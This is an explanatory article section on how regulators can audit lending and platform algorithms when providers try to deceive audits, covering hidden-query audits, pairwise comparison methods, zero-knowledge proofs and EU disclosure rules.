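A platform that recognises an auditor can also change its decisions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching adverts on Meta's services. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. This removed real scams, but it also made the regulators' searches a poor guide to how many were left.

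A platform may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of at most 10 percentage points between a lender's approval rates for men and women, and tests 200 of each. The lender's algorithm would approve 122 men (61%) and 100 women (50%), a gap of 11 points. If the lender changes two women's refusals to approvals, the women's rate rises to 51%, the gap falls to 10 points, and the lender passes.

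The regulator could plant test cases whose real answers it already knows, perhaps because someone sent them earlier from an ordinary account. With five of these among the 400, the chance that the lender changes at least one of them is only about 2.5%.

#### A different model after the audit

A platform can also answer every question honestly and switch models afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies how to limit this. It assumes that the auditor knows what type of model the platform uses, and that the platform must keep giving the same answers to the audited inputs because the auditor can send them again. The auditor chooses queries until every model of that type that fits the answers has nearly the same fairness gap. The platform then can't change the gap by much by switching models.

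Auditing by queries works well for simple algorithms. If a regulator knows that a lender uses a single income cut-off between 1 and 1,024, ten queries identify it, and the lender can't move it without contradicting an earlier answer. But the regulator has then copied the whole rule. With more complicated models, the auditor can sometimes stop before identifying the model, because many models have the same gap between groups.

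The method offers no advantage for very flexible models. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model can fit any set of answers, no audit strategy does better than picking inputs at random. Such a model's answer about one applicant does not limit how it can treat the others.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and an auditor tests 200 of each and finds 100 approvals in both groups. The platform could switch to a model that keeps those answers but approves the other 800 men and refuses the other 800 women, so that it approves 90% of men and 10% of women. To guarantee a gap of no more than 10 points, the auditor would have had to test 900 people in each group. The example shows how little the audited answers constrain such a model, though few lenders would go that far, because they also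 want to pick borrowers who repay. In experiments with common types of model, the more flexible ones were harder to audit reliably. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

### Hiding which questions count

An auditor could avoid special treatment by posing as an ordinary customer. But then the platform's defences against extraction may block the auditor or alter the answers, as the US agencies recommend for suspected distillers. Inria's *PhD Position F/M Defending deployed AI models* (2026), from Le Merrer's group, proposes adapting the tricks that fool auditors so that they mislead attackers. It also raises the question of whether a platform could do this without disrupting regulators' covert audits.

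Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose a way for an auditor to audit a platform openly without revealing which cases are being checked. The platform and the auditor agree on a long list of cases, say 2,000. The platform records its decision on every case and sends the auditor a short code calculated from the full set, which lets the auditor detect any later change to a decision. The auditor then picks 400 cases at random and retrieves only those decisions, without the platform learning which ones.

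The last step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the platform's decisions on four cases are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0, each encrypted so that the platform can't read it. The platform multiplies each encrypted number by the matching decision and adds up the results, which is possible because the encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The total is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can decrypt. The platform does the same calculation whichever case the auditor wants, so it can't tell which one was retrieved. For a small database, one retrieval took about a millisecond.

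Suppose the lender with the 11-point gap has the same approval rates across all 2,000 cases, half of them men and half women. Changing ten women's refusals to approvals would reduce the gap to exactly 10 points. But the lender doesn't know which 400 cases the auditor will pick, and by chance the gap in the sample would exceed the limit about half the time. For a 95% chance of passing, the lender would have to change about 80 decisions.

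| | Lender knows the 400 cases | 400 cases hidden among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the lender must change | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | About 80 of 2,000 (4%) |
| Chance that 5 planted cases catch it | 2.5% | About 18% |
| Chance that 50 planted cases catch it | 22% | About 87% |

Godinot and colleagues calculated similar probabilities for three real datasets and found that hiding the cases often roughly doubled the chance of catching the platform. That may be too optimistic, because their formula gives a number of changes that would let the platform pass, not the smallest such number, and a platform that makes fewer changes is harder to catch. The method also works badly for small minorities, because a few changed decisions can shift a small group's approval rate a lot. In a dataset where one group made up 8% of the cases, even 50 planted cases rarely exposed the deception.

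Hidden questions protect the audit, but they don't reduce what the auditor learns. The auditor still ends up with 400 individual decisions.

### Comparing people without seeing their decisions

In September, Ajarra and Basu proposed an audit in which the auditor submits one person from each group and the platform returns only the difference between the two decisions. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, so for a man and a woman, the result is 1 if the lender would approve only the man, −1 if it would approve only the woman, and 0 if it would treat them the same.

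The average of these answers is the gap in approval rates. Suppose the lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women. In 100 random pairs, about 30 answers would be 1, 20 would be −1 and 50 would be 0. The average is (30 − 20) / 100, or 10 percentage points. With more than two groups, the platform returns the difference for every pair of groups.

Ajarra and Basu's method, ALeBi, keeps a set of candidate functions that predict the answer for any pair. It queries a pair only if the candidates disagree about it, then drops those that predicted the wrong answer. Auditors can also use the remaining function to find where the unfairness lies. On COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, the estimated racial gap was larger among people with several previous arrests, which an overall average would have hidden.

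#### What the comparisons still reveal

An answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions. If the answer is 1, the lender would approve the man and refuse the woman. Only an answer of 0 leaves the decisions uncertain. In the example, half the answers would therefore reveal both decisions. Two separate decisions would carry about 1.97 bits on average, and the comparison carries about 1.49, so it hides only about a quarter of the information.

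An auditor who could choose the pairs freely would learn even more. Once an answer of 1 has shown that the lender approves a particular man, the auditor could compare him with every woman on the list and learn whether the lender approves her (0) or refuses her (1). Ajarra and Basu's rules don't allow this. The auditor must fix the method of pairing people before the audit begins and can then only choose which of the resulting random pairs to query. The platform would have to enforce that rule, which matters as much to confidentiality as the comparisons do.

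#### The hardness result

Ajarra and Basu also prove that it can be hard to plan how to identify a model from comparisons. Given a list of candidate models and a list of permitted queries, an observer wants to know whether a limited number of those queries is enough to tell all the candidates apart. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

The theorem offers platforms less protection than it may seem to. It is about the difficulty of planning the most efficient set of queries, which an observer who can make extra queries doesn't need. It also covers the hardest cases, whereas a real model may be easy to identify. The same planning problem is also NP-complete for ordinary yes-or-no queries, yet Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic models with a couple of thousand queries that returned only labels. The theorem therefore isn't evidence that comparisons are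 safer than ordinary answers.

#### The extraction experiment

To measure confidentiality, Ajarra and Basu define "identity leakage" as the number of bits an audit reveals about which model the platform uses. If 1,000 models were possible before the audit and 20 still fit the answers afterwards, the leakage is log₂(1,000 ÷ 20), or 5.64 bits. They trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on three small datasets about defendants, borrowers and students. In these tests, ALeBi leaked much less than an audit that reconstructs the model from individual decisions.

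The comparison is partly circular, however. In the published chart, leakage is the number of individual decisions that the platform reveals to the auditor. An auditor using ALeBi never requests individual decisions, so the method scores well by design, even though the auditor can work out many of them from the answers. In a fairer test, an attacker would decode every 1 and −1 in ALeBi's comparisons into individual decisions and train a surrogate on them, and the researchers would measure the surrogate's fidelity.

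The results on accuracy are more convincing. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi's estimates of unfairness were generally much closer to the truth than the other methods', although the audit that reconstructs the model had almost no error when it recovered the model exactly. On COMPAS, ALeBi and the method from *Active Fairness Auditing* both estimated the gap to within a hundredth of a percentage point, so the difference hardly matters.

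Ajarra and Basu also tested a version designed for dishonest platforms, which asks about many similar pairs and takes the most common answer. When the platform falsified answers with a probability of 40%, the error in the estimated gap rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 percentage points. By their formula, an audit of 1,000 comparisons with a 5% chance of failure would require repeating each comparison about 530 times at that level of lying. The method fails completely if the platform lies more than half the time.

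### Proving fairness with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof can in principle reveal even less. It lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without showing the data they used. A lender would first commit to a model by publishing a short code derived from its parameters. It would then prove that that model's approval rates for men and women differ by less than 10 percentage points on a certain dataset. The auditor would see neither the parameters nor any individual decision.

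Godinot and colleagues list several methods that researchers have built: proofs that a platform trained a decision tree fairly, audits that reveal neither the model nor the data, and certificates that cover the data a model receives after its release. They note that these methods usually need the platform's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing power. A platform can instead run the model inside secure hardware that certifies the result, but the auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

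Even a perfect proof covers only the model and data specified in it. If the lender proves that one model is fair but uses another for its customers, the proof is still valid. To prevent this, the lender could attach a proof to each customer's decision showing that the committed model made it, though this would require more computing.

A platform can also mislead an auditor through its choice of data. Suppose the lender has approved 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. It could hand over data on 200 men and 200 women, with 100 approvals in each group, and truthfully prove that the approval rates in that sample are equal. Le Merrer describes a method from 2020 that efficiently chooses such a sample and makes it look like one from a fair algorithm. The auditor should therefore choose the data, or at least draw the sample at random.

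| Type of audit | What the auditor receives | How the platform could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Every decision requested | Change a few answers, or switch models afterwards |
| Hidden queries | Every decision requested | Change many answers and risk detection, or switch models afterwards |
| Comparisons | Differences between people's decisions | Falsify most answers, or switch models afterwards |
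| Zero-knowledge proof | Proof that a stated result is true | Use a different model for customers, or choose favourable data |

### What platforms have to disclose

Auditors don't need to infer as much from an algorithm's answers when the law requires platforms to hand over information directly. EU law requires this in several situations and protects secrets differently in each.

#### Data for researchers

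Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can demand data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and can require them to explain how their algorithms work. Researchers can also obtain data that isn't public, if a national regulator approves them and their project. The project must study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children's wellbeing, or how platforms address those risks. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure.

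A platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change such a request. It can do so if it doesn't have the data, or if providing access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The platform must propose another way to meet the researchers' needs, and the regulator decides. The law's introductory text adds that a platform's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data the research needs.

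Suppose researchers want a video platform's ranking scores to find out whether it promotes videos about self-harm to teenagers. The platform might object that spammers could use the scores. It could instead let the researchers analyse them on a secure server and take away only averages for each age group. The researchers could then answer their question without holding the data needed to build a surrogate.

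Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The first enforcement under Article 40 concerned a separate duty to give researchers access to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too difficult. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. None of these cases tested the exception for security and trade secrets, which applies only to requests for non-public data.

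Meta disputed the finding, and TikTok said that loosening its safeguards could conflict with data-protection law. Platforms have good reason to worry about where data ends up. In the 2010s, an academic used a quiz app to collect data on millions of Facebook users and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The approval process addresses part of that risk because a regulator checks the researchers and how they will protect the data.

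Researchers also have concrete reasons to want a legal right to data rather than rely on a platform's goodwill. Godinot and colleagues point to voluntary projects in which platforms repeatedly delayed promised data, or supplied data with errors that undermined published work. During a study of Facebook's effects on the 2020 US election, the platform changed its algorithm without notice.

#### How rankings work

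Regulation 2019/1150 protects businesses that depend on online platforms, such as hotels on a booking site. Article 5 requires platforms and search engines to describe the main factors that determine their rankings and why those factors matter more than others. Article 5(6) exempts them from disclosing their algorithms, or information that would "with reasonable certainty" let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

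Under this wording, a platform needs more than a general fear of gaming to withhold information. A booking site could withhold the exact number of reviews that moves a hotel up its list, because a dishonest hotel could buy that many. The site would find it harder to justify hiding that cancellations count against a hotel, since a hotel that responds by cancelling less often serves its guests better. The exception covers harm to consumers, so a platform worried about competitors has to rely on trade-secret law, which the article leaves in place.

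In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation, including Article 5, because, it said, newer laws cover much of the same material. Article 5(6) was still in force then, and the proposal takes effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. Repeal would end both the duty and the exception, but online platforms would still have to describe the main factors behind their recommendations under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, which has no equivalent exception for manipulation.

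#### Explanations for individuals

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on how much a company must tell a person about an automated decision. The case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile operator refused someone a €10-a-month contract after relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets and would not fully explain the assessment.

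The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The company could instead explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

Counterfactual explanations are easy to understand, but they can leak a lot, since a single precise one may reveal a linear formula's weights. The ruling doesn't require that much precision. A lender could tell an applicant that a somewhat higher income would have led to approval, without calculating the nearest successful application. It could also check applicants' identities so that a fraudster couldn't collect hundreds of explanations under false names.

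If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't create a blanket exemption for trade secrets. The procedure also helps with the bouncer problem, in which an applicant can't tell whether the stated reason for a refusal is true. An authority that receives the actual rule can check the explanation against it without making the rule public.
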